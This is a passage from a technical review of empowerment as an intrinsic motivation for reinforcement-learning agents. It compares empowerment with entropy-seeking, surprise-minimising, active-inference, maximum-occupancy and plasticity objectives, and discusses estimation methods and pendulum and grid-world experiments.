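The cancellation depends on the noise being independent. Suppose a hidden coin decides whether the wires in the two-button panel are straight or crossed. If the outcome is only the lamp, empowerment is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the panel also reveals the coin after each press, the outcome contains one more bit of pure chance, yet empowerment rises to 2 − 1 = 1 bit, because the lamp and the coin together identify the button. The agent still can't decide which lamp lights, but it can decide whether the lamp matches the coin, which counts toward empowerment like any other effect.

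An off switch also makes the screen depend on what the agent does. Being able to choose between a random picture and a blank screen gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, because the two never look the same. The agent has this bit whether the screen is on or off. A surprise minimiser, by contrast, would keep the screen off.

### Variety from one state and variety over a run

So far every entropy has described what can happen from a single starting state. State-entropy maximisation concerns the states an agent visits over a whole run, and Belikov uses an identity to relate the two. Let S be the state the agent is in at a randomly chosen moment of the run, and S' the state that follows. Then

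H(S') = H(S'|S) + I(S;S')

H(S') is now the variety over the whole run. H(S'|S) is the average variety from one state, which empowerment's first term measures. I(S;S') is how much knowing the current state alone reduces uncertainty about the next.

For example, a caretaker works in four rooms, each with a door to every other. At each step the caretaker stays or moves, with all four rooms equally likely. Knowing the current room doesn't help predict the next one, so the identity reads 2 = 2 + 0. By comparison, a passenger who can't get off a tram goes round a loop of 64 stops in a fixed order. The passenger visits every stop equally often, but each stop determines the next, so the identity reads 6 = 0 + 6. The passenger has three times the caretaker's coverage in bits, but no empowerment.

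Since I(S;S') can't be negative, variety over the run is at least as large as the average variety from one state. An agent that keeps many options open and uses them will therefore achieve some coverage, but the identity doesn't guarantee more. Belikov points out that such an agent could stay in a relatively small area, switching between the many states it can reach there.

The intuitive description of empowerment, "wide coverage and predictable effects", would most naturally be H(S') − H(S'|S,A), the variety over the whole run minus the uncertainty that remains once the state and the action are both known. This is a well-defined quantity, but it isn't empowerment. Adding and subtracting H(S'|S) gives

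H(S') − H(S'|S,A) = [H(S') − H(S'|S)] + [H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,A)]

which is the chain rule for mutual information:

I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'|S)

Only I(A;S'|S) involves the agent's choices, and empowerment maximises this term at each state. The other term, I(S;S'), rewards the agent for being somewhere that evolves predictably on its own. The tram passenger gets 6 bits from I(S;S') and none from I(A;S'|S), while the caretaker gets none from the first and 2 from the second, so the passenger scores much higher on the combined measure.

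Belikov explains that people who train agents can confuse the two quantities by accident. A common way to estimate mutual information is to train a network to pick out the real outcome from among decoys. If the decoys come from all of the agent's stored experience, the network estimates I(S,A;S'). In his example from a strategy game, the player has a base and five workers in daylight. A few seconds later the scene is almost the same, while the decoys show other parts of the map, other armies and other stages of the game. The network can identify the real outcome without using the action, and once it does, it stops learning about actions.

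Belikov also warns about using this estimate as a reward. H(S') is the same for every episode in a batch of experience, so it doesn't reward the particular actions that widened the agent's coverage. The agent can still increase its reward by making its transitions easier for the network to predict, and it may do this by visiting only a few predictable states. An estimate of empowerment needs harder decoys, outcomes that would have followed from the same starting state under different actions. Belikov suggests generating them with a world model, a network that has learned to simulate the environment.

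### Options held and options used

The caretaker uses all of the available doors, but an agent that only seeks high empowerment need not, for example when it is in the central cell of the small grid. Chen and Prokopenko describe such an agent as choosing the action that will make its potential empowerment highest at the next step. In the best cell of a maze, it therefore gains nothing by moving if it can stay put.

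Once the agent has settled there, the entropy of its visits falls towards zero, which is the worst possible result for state-entropy maximisation and the best for surprise minimisation. From outside, the agent looks just like one that has retreated to a dark room. But if someone quietly walled up the exits, its position would become worse for maximising empowerment and no worse for minimising surprise.

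*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, a 2022 paper that proposes a rival objective, makes this a general criticism, arguing that agents driven by empowerment collapse to deterministic behaviour in environments they know. Salge and colleagues accept much of the point. They write that an agent with high empowerment is in a perfectly satisfactory position by that measure even if it knows little about its surroundings, whereas a curious agent would explore them.

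An agent rewarded for the mutual information it actually achieves no longer stays still, because it has to use its options, but it remains attached to one place. The caretaker already achieves the full 2 bits available in the four rooms and gains nothing by leaving unless more is available elsewhere.

### The switch and the notebook

Each of the original drives fails in a characteristic way, and Hugessen and colleagues built two small games that show both failures. In a static maze, the surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still, while the surprise-seeking agent found the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimising agent caught the butterflies, which reduced the number of arrangements it could see, while the surprise-seeking agent learned to leave them alone.

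An agent driven by empowerment avoids the random screen and the sealed room, but it can get stuck in another way. Belikov describes an agent that fixates on a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to manipulate and gives immediate, predictable feedback. He calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to the hold that computer games can have on people.

A toy such as a switch with 64 settings, any of which the agent can select in one action, gives 6 bits of empowerment even in an otherwise empty cell. Five steps of free movement on the unbounded grid described earlier give only 5.93 bits. The agent would have to look six steps ahead to prefer the open grid, which then gives 6.41 bits.

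A longer horizon wouldn't help if the toy could also keep a record. Belikov gives the agent a notebook in which it writes one of K symbols at each step. After k steps, anyone who reads the notebook can recover every action, so the mutual information can reach k log2 K bits. With 26 letters and five steps, the maximum is 23.5 bits, which the agent reaches by writing letters at random. He says that, similarly, an agent that can change the pixels of an image may fill it with something that looks like noise, and two agents may exchange arbitrary messages and answer each other predictably.

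An agent that maximises state entropy gets stuck watching noise, such as a random screen. The agent with the image is in effect making its own random screen, and an agent that maximises achieved mutual information can get stuck doing this. The predictability term does not prevent it, because the agent chooses its scribbles and can therefore predict them perfectly, which makes H(S'|A) zero.

Whether this is a failure is debatable. The agent does control the switch, and empowerment measures that control correctly. But it counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so 64 positions of a useless switch count as much as 64 places to live. Whoever defines the outcome can leave the notebook out, but that requires judging which differences matter, and the formula was supposed to work without such a judgement.

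### Limiting the agent's energy

Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve this, since other rewards based on information have the same problem. He proposes changing the world instead. People with a gaming habit still have to stop and eat, so he gives the agent a store of energy that every action depletes and food restores. As energy runs low, movements become weaker and less accurate, which raises H(S'|A) and lowers empowerment. The agent should then leave the toy to find food, although nobody has given it a reward for eating.

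In his example, the effective action is m(e)·a + σ(e)·ε, where e is the energy as a share of the maximum, a is the intended action and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The strength m can equal e, and the noise σ can equal −ln e, within limits. If the average of a² is capped at 100, the formula for the Gaussian channel gives a capacity of about 6.4 bits at 90% energy, 2.9 bits at 50% and 0.1 bits at 10%. An agent that looks far enough ahead would therefore have a strong reason to keep its energy up.

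Belikov presents this as a research proposal and reports no results. He plans to measure how long agents spend on toys, their mean energy and how much of the space they cover, and to compare these agents with ones whose energy has no effect on their actions.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tested empowerment in an agent with limited energy, though for a different purpose. The agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can hold up to 30 units of energy. Every step uses one unit, a meal restores up to 15, and an agent with no energy can never move again. Food comes and goes at random, and the agent can only tell whether a source has any by standing on it.

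The agent that maximised empowerment went to one of the two food sources and explored only the cells nearby. An agent rewarded instead for taking varied paths through the world travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute the empowered agent's behaviour to its horizon of five steps. The corners are eight steps apart, so the agent's calculation never included the second food source. A horizon of ten would have meant almost ten million action sequences for each state. The paper also says that an agent has more control near food. The outcome in the experiment includes the agent's energy, and away from food every sequence of five steps uses the same amount. Near food, the agent can change how much energy it will have by choosing whether to eat, so the food may have attracted it as something to control.

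This is weak evidence against Belikov's proposal, because the grid was tiny and contained no separate toy, and the agent moved as accurately on low energy as on high, stopping only when it had none. Still, it suggests that scarcity can make an agent look after itself without making it range more widely. The proposal also has an obvious gap, since an agent with a switch beside its food supply would never need to leave.

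Belikov also considers whether other agents could stop an agent from camping in a comfortable niche. They can disturb the niche, compete for it, or change the world too quickly for camping to last. But he notes that they may behave too predictably to disturb anything, or may settle into an arrangement in which each keeps its own toy.

### What remains of the synthesis

Empowerment and coverage coincide in one setting, a world without noise where the agent can get from any state to any other within its horizon. If the agent acts so as to achieve its full empowerment there, it will end up in every state equally often, which also maximises state entropy. But every state then has the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another on that measure. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do anything see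 no structure in the world. They point out that the same thing happens to an agent whose sensors record every action it has taken, as the notebook does.

Outside that setting, the synthesis holds in a narrower sense. Empowerment combines variety with predictability in that it is high when the agent could bring about many outcomes that would surprise someone who didn't know its choice but not someone who did. The variety is in what the agent could produce from where it is now, whether or not it does, and the predictability concerns only the effects of its own actions.

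*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats empowerment and two competing theories of motivation as ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. On this view, empowerment belongs with the drive for variety, and subtracting H(S'|A) excludes the variety that the agent's actions don't explain. Empowerment doesn't include surprise minimisation, which aims to reduce the variety itself.

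## Other theories that join variety with predictability

Empowerment requires that the agent's actions predict the outcome. Several other theories of motivation also combine variety with predictability, but they base the prediction on something else, such as the agent's past or the hidden state of its surroundings.

### Predicting from the past

The tram passenger's 6 bits of I(S;S') are a simple case of predictive information, the mutual information between what an agent has sensed and what it will sense:

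I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future|past)

Ay, Der and colleagues applied this measure to robots in 2008. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes their method as a learning rule that raises a robot's predictive information without giving its sensors any predefined meaning. A robot that always senses the same thing scores zero, because H(future) is zero. A robot that senses pure noise also scores zero, because its past readings don't help to predict its future ones.

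An agent therefore gains neither predictive information nor empowerment from the dark room or the noisy TV. But Chen and Prokopenko point out that predictive information depends on the policy the agent follows, whereas empowerment is calculated as if the agent were free to choose any action.

If the caretaker with four connected rooms moves at random, as before, predictive information is 0 bits. If the caretaker walks round the rooms in a fixed order, it is 2 bits, the most that four rooms allow. Empowerment is 2 bits either way, because the same doors are open. The mutual information that the caretaker actually achieves between actions and outcomes falls from 2 bits on the random walk to 0 on the fixed round. In this world, predictive information and achieved mutual information can't add up to more than 2 bits, so a caretaker who already visits every room equally often can become more predictable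 from the past only by making fewer free choices.

Chen and Prokopenko found a similar split in a simulated magnet, where each atom senses how well it aligns with its neighbours and can flip or stay as it is. Predictive information fell almost to zero under strong coupling, because the atoms stopped flipping and their sensor readings stayed the same. Empowerment was highest there, because a flip would change the reading of an atom among aligned neighbours, even if the atom never flipped.

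### Changing when the agent acts and observes

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, keep the agent's actions as the predictor but vary the timing. In their generalised empowerment, the agent acts for T_a steps, a gap of ΔT steps may follow, and every state from then until step T_e counts as part of the outcome:

C = max over p(a) of I(A_0, …, A_{Ta−1}; S_{Ta+ΔT}, …, S_{Te})

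Ordinary empowerment is the case where the agent acts until the end and only the last state counts. If the agent acts once and the whole path afterwards counts, the measure becomes a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed causal entropic forcing in 2013. In it, an agent acts to maximise the entropy of the paths its future might take. A boat adrift in a storm could score well because it has many possible paths. The kicked version counts only the variety that the single action determines, so the storm doesn't raise the score.

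Whether an action adds to empowerment can depend on when we measure the outcome. Suppose an agent's only choice is whether to ring a bell whose sound soon dies away. Its empowerment is 0 bits if we count only a much later state, because ringing makes no difference to that state, but 1 bit if we count the whole path.

In a third version, the agent acts once and a single state is observed in the distant future. This version is closely related to Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast small disturbances grow in a physical system, but it includes only disturbances that the agent can cause.

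To calculate these quantities, Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the actions and the noise are both small. The world then behaves like several Gaussian channels side by side, one for each independent direction in which the agent can push it. The capacity in bits is

C = Σ ½ log2(1 + ρ_i σ_i)

where ρ_i measures how strongly the world responds in direction i, and σ_i is the share of the agent's limited power that goes there. The best division gives more power to the more responsive directions and may give none to the weakest. In a simulated pendulum, all three versions led the agent to the upright position.

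All the measures in this family capture how much actions determine later states, so they all subtract the same kind of noise. The scheme unifies measures that differ in timing, but excludes theories that predict from something other than actions.

### Risk and ambiguity

Active inference is a theory of action based on Friston's free-energy principle. An agent compares plans by their expected free energy, written G, and favours those with low values. Kiefer gives the formula in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. For any one plan, let O be the observation it will lead to and S the hidden state behind that observation. Then

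G = Σ q(o) log2 [q(o)/p(o)] + H(O|S)

The sum, called the risk, compares q(o), the probability of each observation under the plan, with p(o), its probability under the agent's preferences. H(O|S) is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state.

Suppose an animal's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. A plan certain to leave it warm has a risk of 0.15 bits, and one equally likely to leave it warm or cold has a risk of 0.74 bits. If the animal senses temperature exactly, neither plan has any ambiguity. If its senses signal warm or cold at random, every plan has 1 bit of ambiguity.

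The same formula can take another form:

G = −Σ q(o) log2 p(o) − [H(O) − H(O|S)]

The sum is now the average surprise relative to the agent's preferences. These preferences are built into the agent, whereas in surprise minimisation the agent learns its model from the states it visits. The bracketed term is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from its observation. It has the same form as the mutual information in empowerment, with the hidden state in place of the action.

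### Is empowerment active inference without risk?

Kiefer cites a 2021 claim by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which every plan carries the same risk. The claim is hard to reconcile with information gain. If an agent has no preferences among observations, G depends on information gain alone. In the room with four doors, the agent already knows where each door leads, so it would learn nothing from any plan. The random screen offers 4 bits of information gain if the picture counts as part of the hidden state, since the agent can find out which picture came up only by looking. This agent would then choose the screen, while an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the doors.

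Friston and colleagues' claim, however, concerns a fuller quantity called generalised free energy, which also rewards entropy in the agent's choice among plans. If every plan has the same risk, and one leaves that constant out, minimising generalised free energy means maximising

H(plan) − H(O|S)

With four reliable doors, this is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, the same as empowerment. If the doors fail half the time, they still carry equal risk as long as the agent has no preference among the places. If the agent can see where it lands, the ambiguity is also still zero, because ambiguity includes noise in the agent's senses but not in the doors. The expression therefore stays at 2 bits, while empowerment falls to 0.45.

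Kiefer also works in the other direction, deriving a kind of free energy from empowerment, and this derivation includes the missing term, H(S|plan), which is the uncertainty about the final state once the agent has chosen its plan. An agent that seeks empowerment should lower this uncertainty, whereas an agent that seeks information gain prefers plans whose results stay uncertain until it observes them. The claim by Friston and colleagues therefore holds in a world without noise where each plan leads to a different observation, but not in general.

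### Maximum occupancy

The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed in 2022, drops the demand for predictability. At each step the agent earns

−α log2 p(a|s) − β log2 p(s'|s,a)

which is the surprise of its own action plus the surprise of the state that follows, with weights α and β. On average this is

αH(A|s) + βH(S'|s,A)

and the agent maximises the total over its whole future, with later steps counting for less. If both weights are 1, the average reward is H(A,S'), the joint entropy of the action and the next state. Mutual information can be written as H(A) + H(S') − H(A,S'), so empowerment subtracts the quantity that this version of maximum occupancy raises.

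A negative β rewards varied actions with predictable results. Kiefer notes that this approximates empowerment, though it departs from the spirit of the principle. With α = 1 and β = −1, the reward in a given state is

H(A) − H(S'|A)

The first term comes from the mirror form of mutual information and the second from the original form, so the difference equals the mutual information only when H(A) = H(S'). The two repaired panels described earlier both have an empowerment of 2 bits. On this measure, the panel with a random display scores 2 − 3 = −1 bit, and the panel with duplicate buttons scores 3 − 0 = 3 bits. A sealed room with four dead buttons scores 2 bits, as much as the room with four working doors. Kiefer mixes the same terms when deriving free energy from empowerment, so that derivation has the same limitation.

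Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that food is valuable because an animal that eats can keep moving and acting, which reverses the usual view that curiosity evolved because it leads to reward. Their main objection to empowerment is that it leads to deterministic behaviour. The algorithm Tiomkin and colleagues use behaves this way, since at each real step the agent takes the single action that leads to the highest value.

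Kiefer replies that empowerment also raises the entropy of actions, but this is true only of how empowerment is calculated. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also criticise active inference for always selecting one plan. Kiefer replies more convincingly here that in the full version of the theory, the agent draws its plan from a distribution whose entropy it also tries to raise.

### Death as an absorbing state

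Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that an agent seeking only variety would avoid fatal risks, because death is an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave. A dead agent has no choice of action and its state never changes, so it gets no reward from then on. Suppose a living agent gets a reward of 2 bits at every step, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Its future is then worth 20 bits, so it wouldn't give up that future for a fatal leap worth 6 bits.

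Kiefer objects that real death isn't a state of low entropy. A dead body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, and its matter can then be arranged in far more ways than when it was alive. If the model included this, death ought to attract an agent that maximises occupancy. The agent avoids death only because the modeller separated it from its environment and stopped counting when it died.

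The strength of this objection depends on β. Kiefer reports that the 2022 experiments set β to zero by default, which leaves only the entropy of actions. A dead body takes no actions, so its decay would not count. With a positive β, the decay would count if the state included it. Even with β at zero, someone has to decide which events are the agent's actions. Empowerment relies on the same decision, since it measures a channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. The objection therefore concerns an assumption that the theories share, so it gives little reason to prefer empowerment.

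### What the theories have in common

Kiefer concludes that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation, which means choosing the most varied behaviour that a constraint allows. In empowerment, the constraint is that outcomes must follow from actions. In active inference, observations must fit the agent's model of the world, including its preferences. In maximum occupancy, on Kiefer's reading, the agent must continue to exist.

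| Objective | Raises | Lowers | Conditions on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Entropy of outcomes, H(S') | Entropy of outcomes given actions, H(S'\|A) | The current state, with a free choice of actions |
| Predictive information | Entropy of future sensations | Their entropy given past sensations | The agent's policy |
| Expected free energy | Entropy of observations, H(O) | Their entropy given the hidden state, H(O\|S), and surprise relative to preferences | One plan at a time |
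| Maximum occupancy | Entropy of actions, H(A\|s), and of next states given actions, H(S'\|s,A) | Nothing, unless a weight is negative | Each state along the agent's future path |

These theories share a general resemblance, but they aren't interchangeable. The agent raises a different entropy under each, and the constraint often determines what it does. For example, the random screen is worthless to an agent that maximizes empowerment but attractive to one that maximizes information gain. Empowerment is therefore one of several natural ways to combine variety with predictability.

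### Knowledge and control

Predictability can come from knowing the world or from controlling it. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) treats sensors and actuators as "bridges" between the agent and the world, and considers what the agent can learn about a hidden variable through them. Csaky shows that an agent can perfectly identify a hidden variable of any size while having zero empowerment, or have any number of bits of empowerment while learning nothing about the variable.

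*Prediction and Empowerment* is a working draft, and Csaky used a language model to help draft the proofs. Simple examples are enough to confirm this result, though. A prisoner who can see a clock through a window knows the time exactly but can't change it. A person in a dark room who can turn a dial to any of eight positions, and feel its position, has 3 bits of empowerment but learns nothing about a number written on the wall.

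Csaky adds that an agent can predict something by overwriting it. A teacher who wipes a blackboard without reading it can predict perfectly that the board will be blank, but doesn't know what was on it. A low H(S'|A) can arise this way, so it isn't evidence that the agent understands its surroundings.

The difference matters when a task depends on the hidden variable. In one of Csaky's examples, an agent can either learn a hidden 4-bit value that it needs or control an irrelevant 8-bit setting. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the setting, so it has to guess the hidden value and is right one time in 16.

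### Learning as the mirror of empowerment

Abel and colleagues measure an agent's openness to influence as plasticity, the directed information from its observations to its actions. Empowerment is defined the same way but in the opposite direction, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, and Alice's empowerment equals Bob's plasticity. An agent that ignores everything it observes has zero plasticity, whether it repeats one action or acts at random.

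Empowerment and plasticity have a joint upper limit. Over the same stretch of time, the information that flows from actions to observations, plus the information that flows back, equals the total mutual information between the two sequences, given what came before. That total can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so over T rounds empowerment and plasticity add up to at most T times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever number is smaller.

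Suppose an agent and its environment take turns sending a 0 or a 1. If the agent chooses at random and the environment copies it, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment per round and no plasticity. The agent has about 1 bit of plasticity per round and no empowerment if the environment chooses at random and the agent copies its last signal. Intermediate arrangements can give the agent some of each, but never more than 1 bit per round in total.

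Csaky derives a related limit from the interface's capacity. If all the dependence between actions and observations passes through an interface that carries at most b bits, the information flows in the two directions add up to at most b bits. An agent with a narrow interface may use most of that capacity for easy control and have little left for learning.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The mouse's control over the light increases gradually from room to room until it is complete in the rightmost one. If the coin's bias drifts over time, a mouse in the leftmost room can follow the drift closely but can't affect the light, while a mouse that always stays in the rightmost room can never detect the drift.

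This bound applies to the influence a particular agent exerts, so it doesn't directly limit empowerment as a property of a state. An agent could be in a state that offers many options and spend its time observing. The conflict arises when it uses those options. According to Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a summary of a talk and the discussion around it, Abel also stressed that the bound matters only near the limit. An agent with little of either quantity can increase one without giving up any of the other.

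The definition of plasticity also leaves out some ordinary learning. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its past actions already determine everything it observes. A rat that learns its way around a fixed maze would have zero plasticity. They suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since an agent that has forgotten part of its past can still find a deterministic world uncertain.

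An agent that must both learn and control can alternate between learning and control, because the bound applies only when both quantities cover the same periods. In the talk, Abel described effective exploration as causing varied outcomes and then changing behaviour in response. An agent that acts at random causes varied outcomes but does not change its behaviour in response to them.

Hadi also reports that the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested, in conversation and without supporting data, that children seek gains in empowerment rather than high empowerment, since they lose interest in a toy once they have mastered it. An agent that sought gains would have a reason to walk away from Belikov's switch with many settings, because the switch offers no further gain once the agent can work it.

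## What artificial agents do under these objectives

Most agents that researchers train don't know in advance how their surroundings will respond to their actions, so they must estimate empowerment from a record of what they did and what happened next. They pursue this estimate, including its errors, so two estimators of the same quantity can lead to different behaviour.

### Guessing the action from its result

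The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome under every action sequence. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) calculate that the computation required grows with the square of the number of states and exponentially with the horizon. An agent that sees black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible states, far too many to list.

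Their method starts from the mirror form, H(A) − H(A|S'). The agent knows H(A), because it chooses how often to use each action. It doesn't know p(a|s'), the probability that action a led to outcome s', so it trains a neural network to supply a guess, q(a|s'). (The network also sees the starting state, which the formulas here leave out.) Using the guess in place of the true probability can only raise the average surprise:

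average of −log2 q(a|s') = H(A|S') + D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the guess, averaged over outcomes. It is zero for a perfect guess and positive otherwise. Rearranging gives

H(A) + average of log2 q(a|s') = I(A;S') − D

so the left-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information. The agent can calculate it from experience alone. It acts, looks at the result, and checks what probability the network gave to the action it had actually taken. Mohamed and Rezende took the bound from earlier work by Barber and Agakov. They improve the network and the action distribution in turn, so that the estimate rises towards empowerment from below.

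In the central cell of the small grid, four moves lead to four different neighbours, and H(A) is 2 bits. A network that gives the correct move a probability of 0.7 produces an estimate of 2 − 0.51 = 1.49 bits. One that rates all four moves equally likely produces 0 bits, and one that gives the correct move only 0.1 produces −1.32 bits. The cell's empowerment is 2 bits in all three cases. Since these errors always lower the estimate, an agent that seeks high estimates may prefer places where its network has been trained.

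Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in grid worlds of up to 400 states, with five actions and a horizon of five. The network's only input was images of the grid. The estimated and exact values were both highest in the middle of a large room, at the crossing of a cross-shaped room, and near both doors in a world with two rooms. In the two-room world, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. These figures are consistent with estimates that ranked the positions correctly but were somewhat off in level or scale. Such errors don't matter to an agent that only looks for the highest value.

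Further experiments used worlds too large for an exact calculation of empowerment. In one, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, an agent in a maze with spreading lava built a wall that kept the lava out of its corridor. These experiments were demonstrations and did not include scores for competing methods.

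A third world shows the effect of the second entropy, H(S'|A). A predator chased the agent across a simulated surface, and the agent reappeared at a random location whenever it was caught. The agent learned to escape. Suppose capture is certain and there are 100 equally likely places to reappear. The outcome entropy is then 6.64 bits, which an objective that rewards variety would score highly, but H(S'|A) is also 6.64 bits, so empowerment is zero.

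### Predicting the outcome

The outcome form, H(S') − H(S'|A), needs two models. Model f predicts the outcome from the action, and model m predicts it without knowing the action. Both also see the starting state. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, trains a pair of this kind. If D_f and D_m are the average divergences of the two models from the truth, then

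average of [log2 f(s'|a) − log2 m(s')] = I(A;S') − D_f + D_m

Errors in f lower the estimate, as in the mirror form, but errors in m raise it, so the estimate is no longer a bound in either direction. Suppose the agent reaches the central cell for the first time. Its model f already predicts the results of the four moves correctly, but m has not been trained on this cell and assigns equal probability to 64 cells. The estimate is then 0 + 6 = 6 bits, three times the true value, and falls to 2 bits as m learns. An agent that pursued this estimate would be drawn to the cell partly because the cell was new.

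More data doesn't always remove the error. Belikov points out that many pairs of states in a grid are connected by only one action, whereas several outcomes may follow from one state. A simple model that predicts a single bell curve will put its peak between those outcomes. For example, suppose an agent at a fork can step one metre left or right, landing around its target with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Its choice is worth 1 bit, but if m is the best-fitting single bell curve and f is exact, the estimate is 3.33 bits. With steps of two metres, the estimate rises to 4.32 bits although the agent still has only two options, so it would learn to prefer wide forks.

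Kobayashi notes that modelling errors may lead the agent to favour states where its own intervention increases uncertainty. This is acceptable for his purpose of helping a robot explore while it learns a task. A policy trained for the task proposes several actions, and the empowerment estimate influences which of them the robot takes. Kobayashi reports better performance on difficult simulated locomotion tasks. Some of the benefit could come from curiosity about poorly modelled states, since the estimate rewards both curiosity and control.

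Mohamed and Rezende also developed methods that rely on a model of outcomes, and found them less efficient than guessing the action.

### Telling real outcomes from decoys

Contrastive estimation avoids modelling probabilities directly. In a common version called InfoNCE, a network sees a starting state, an action and N candidate outcomes, only one of which really followed. It divides its confidence among the candidates, and its loss is the average of −log2 of the share it gives to the real one. The estimate of mutual information is

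log2 N − loss

which can't exceed log2 N, however much control the agent has.

As in the strategy game Belikov describes, decoys drawn from other starting states give the network credit for what the state alone reveals, as well as for what the action adds.

Suppose a robot spends equal time in 32 rooms, each with two buttons and two lamps, and never changes room during a trial. It presses the two buttons equally often. If each button reliably lights its own lamp, the state and action together give 6 bits about the outcome, 5 about the room and 1 about the lamp. If the buttons break and one of the lamps lights at random, the robot has no control over the lamps, but the measure only falls from 6 bits to 5.

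The limit on the estimate makes the loss look even smaller. With 32 candidates, a perfectly trained network would estimate about 4.6 bits for the working buttons and 4.2 for the broken ones. If all the decoys came from the same room, the estimates would be about 1 bit and 0 bits. An agent rewarded with the shuffled version therefore gains little by repairing the buttons.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

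Balancing a pendulum is a common test for agents that seek empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues simulated a one-kilogram weight on a one-metre arm, with a motor that could apply at most 1 newton-metre. Holding the arm horizontal would take 9.8 newton-metres, and the motor could hold it only about 6 degrees from hanging straight down, so the agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. It had the equations of motion but no reward for reaching the top. At each moment, it calculated empowerment half a second ahead for the states it could move to next, and took the action leading to the highest value.

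The agent swung the pendulum to the top in about 13 seconds and then kept it there with very small forces. Two variants with different timing, the one related to Lyapunov exponents and the "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, got it there in about 10 seconds. The map of empowerment over angles and speeds resembled the map engineers would get by rewarding the upright position directly.

The agent seeks the upright position because gravity there pulls the pendulum further in whatever direction the agent pushes it, so a small push soon makes a large difference. If the agent pushes the pendulum while it hangs down, gravity pulls it back toward the bottom.

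A simplified calculation shows how this affects the two entropies. Suppose the agent gives the pendulum one small push and reads its angle half a second later. A push that changes the speed by 10 degrees per second moves an upright pendulum by 7.3 degrees in that time, and a hanging one by 3.2 degrees. If the pushes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second, and the sensor has a typical error of 1 degree, the formula for the Gaussian channel gives the first two rows of the table.

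| Position and noise | h(S') | h(S'\|A) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, sensor error only | 4.93 | 2.05 | 2.88 |
| Hanging, sensor error only | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1.74 |
| Upright, sensor error and gusts | 5.09 | 3.97 | 1.12 |
| Hanging, sensor error and gusts | 3.94 | 2.96 | 0.98 |

With sensor error alone, h(S'|A) is the same in both positions, and the upright pendulum has more empowerment because its outcomes vary more. The last two rows add random gusts that strike at the same time as the push and are half as strong. Gravity amplifies a gust just as it amplifies a push, so h(S'|A) is higher when the pendulum is upright, and the upright position's advantage shrinks from 1.14 bits to 0.14. If the sensor were perfect and the gusts were the only noise, the two positions would have equal empowerment.

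Tiomkin and colleagues use a capacity formula with noise of the same size in every state. The preference for the top in their experiments therefore came entirely from outcome entropy, and an agent that considered only the variety of outcomes its pushes could produce would also have climbed under the same noise. The experiments are good evidence that sensitivity to control can guide behaviour, but they don't test the predictability term.

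The same method balanced two harder systems. One was a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its links, which the agent swung from hanging to upright within a 30-second simulation. The other was a pole on a ten-kilogram cart, where the agent could push only the cart. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that such a short-sighted rule could control something as complex as a humanoid robot, and expect that it would need to be combined with specific goals and a learned model. Success also depends on the settings, since the earlier pendulum stayed hanging under some combinations of time step and power limit.

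### Learning to balance from data

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, removed the need for known equations. Their method treats the world as a Gaussian channel,

S' = G(s)A + noise

where A is a sequence of actions and G(s) is a table of numbers describing how strongly each action affects each part of the outcome from state s. A network learns G(s) from experience. The method then calculates the capacity from G(s), one direction at a time, as Tiomkin and colleagues later did. For images and complicated machines, other networks first translate the observations and actions into a form in which this straight-line relationship roughly holds.

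Zhao and colleagues compared their Gaussian estimator with two that infer the action from its result, including Mohamed and Rezende's. Agents trained with each of the three learned to keep a ball near the middle of a box, where it could move freely in every direction. Only agents trained with the Gaussian estimator consistently balanced a pendulum. Its average estimates also varied less between runs than those of the other methods, over ten training runs on each of four simple systems.

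In another version of the pendulum test, the agent saw images of 64 by 64 pixels, two consecutive frames at a time so that it could judge speed. The Gaussian method again swung the pendulum up and balanced it, while Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high value. The Gaussian method also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, using a horizon of 64 steps, but in that test it was compared only with random actions.

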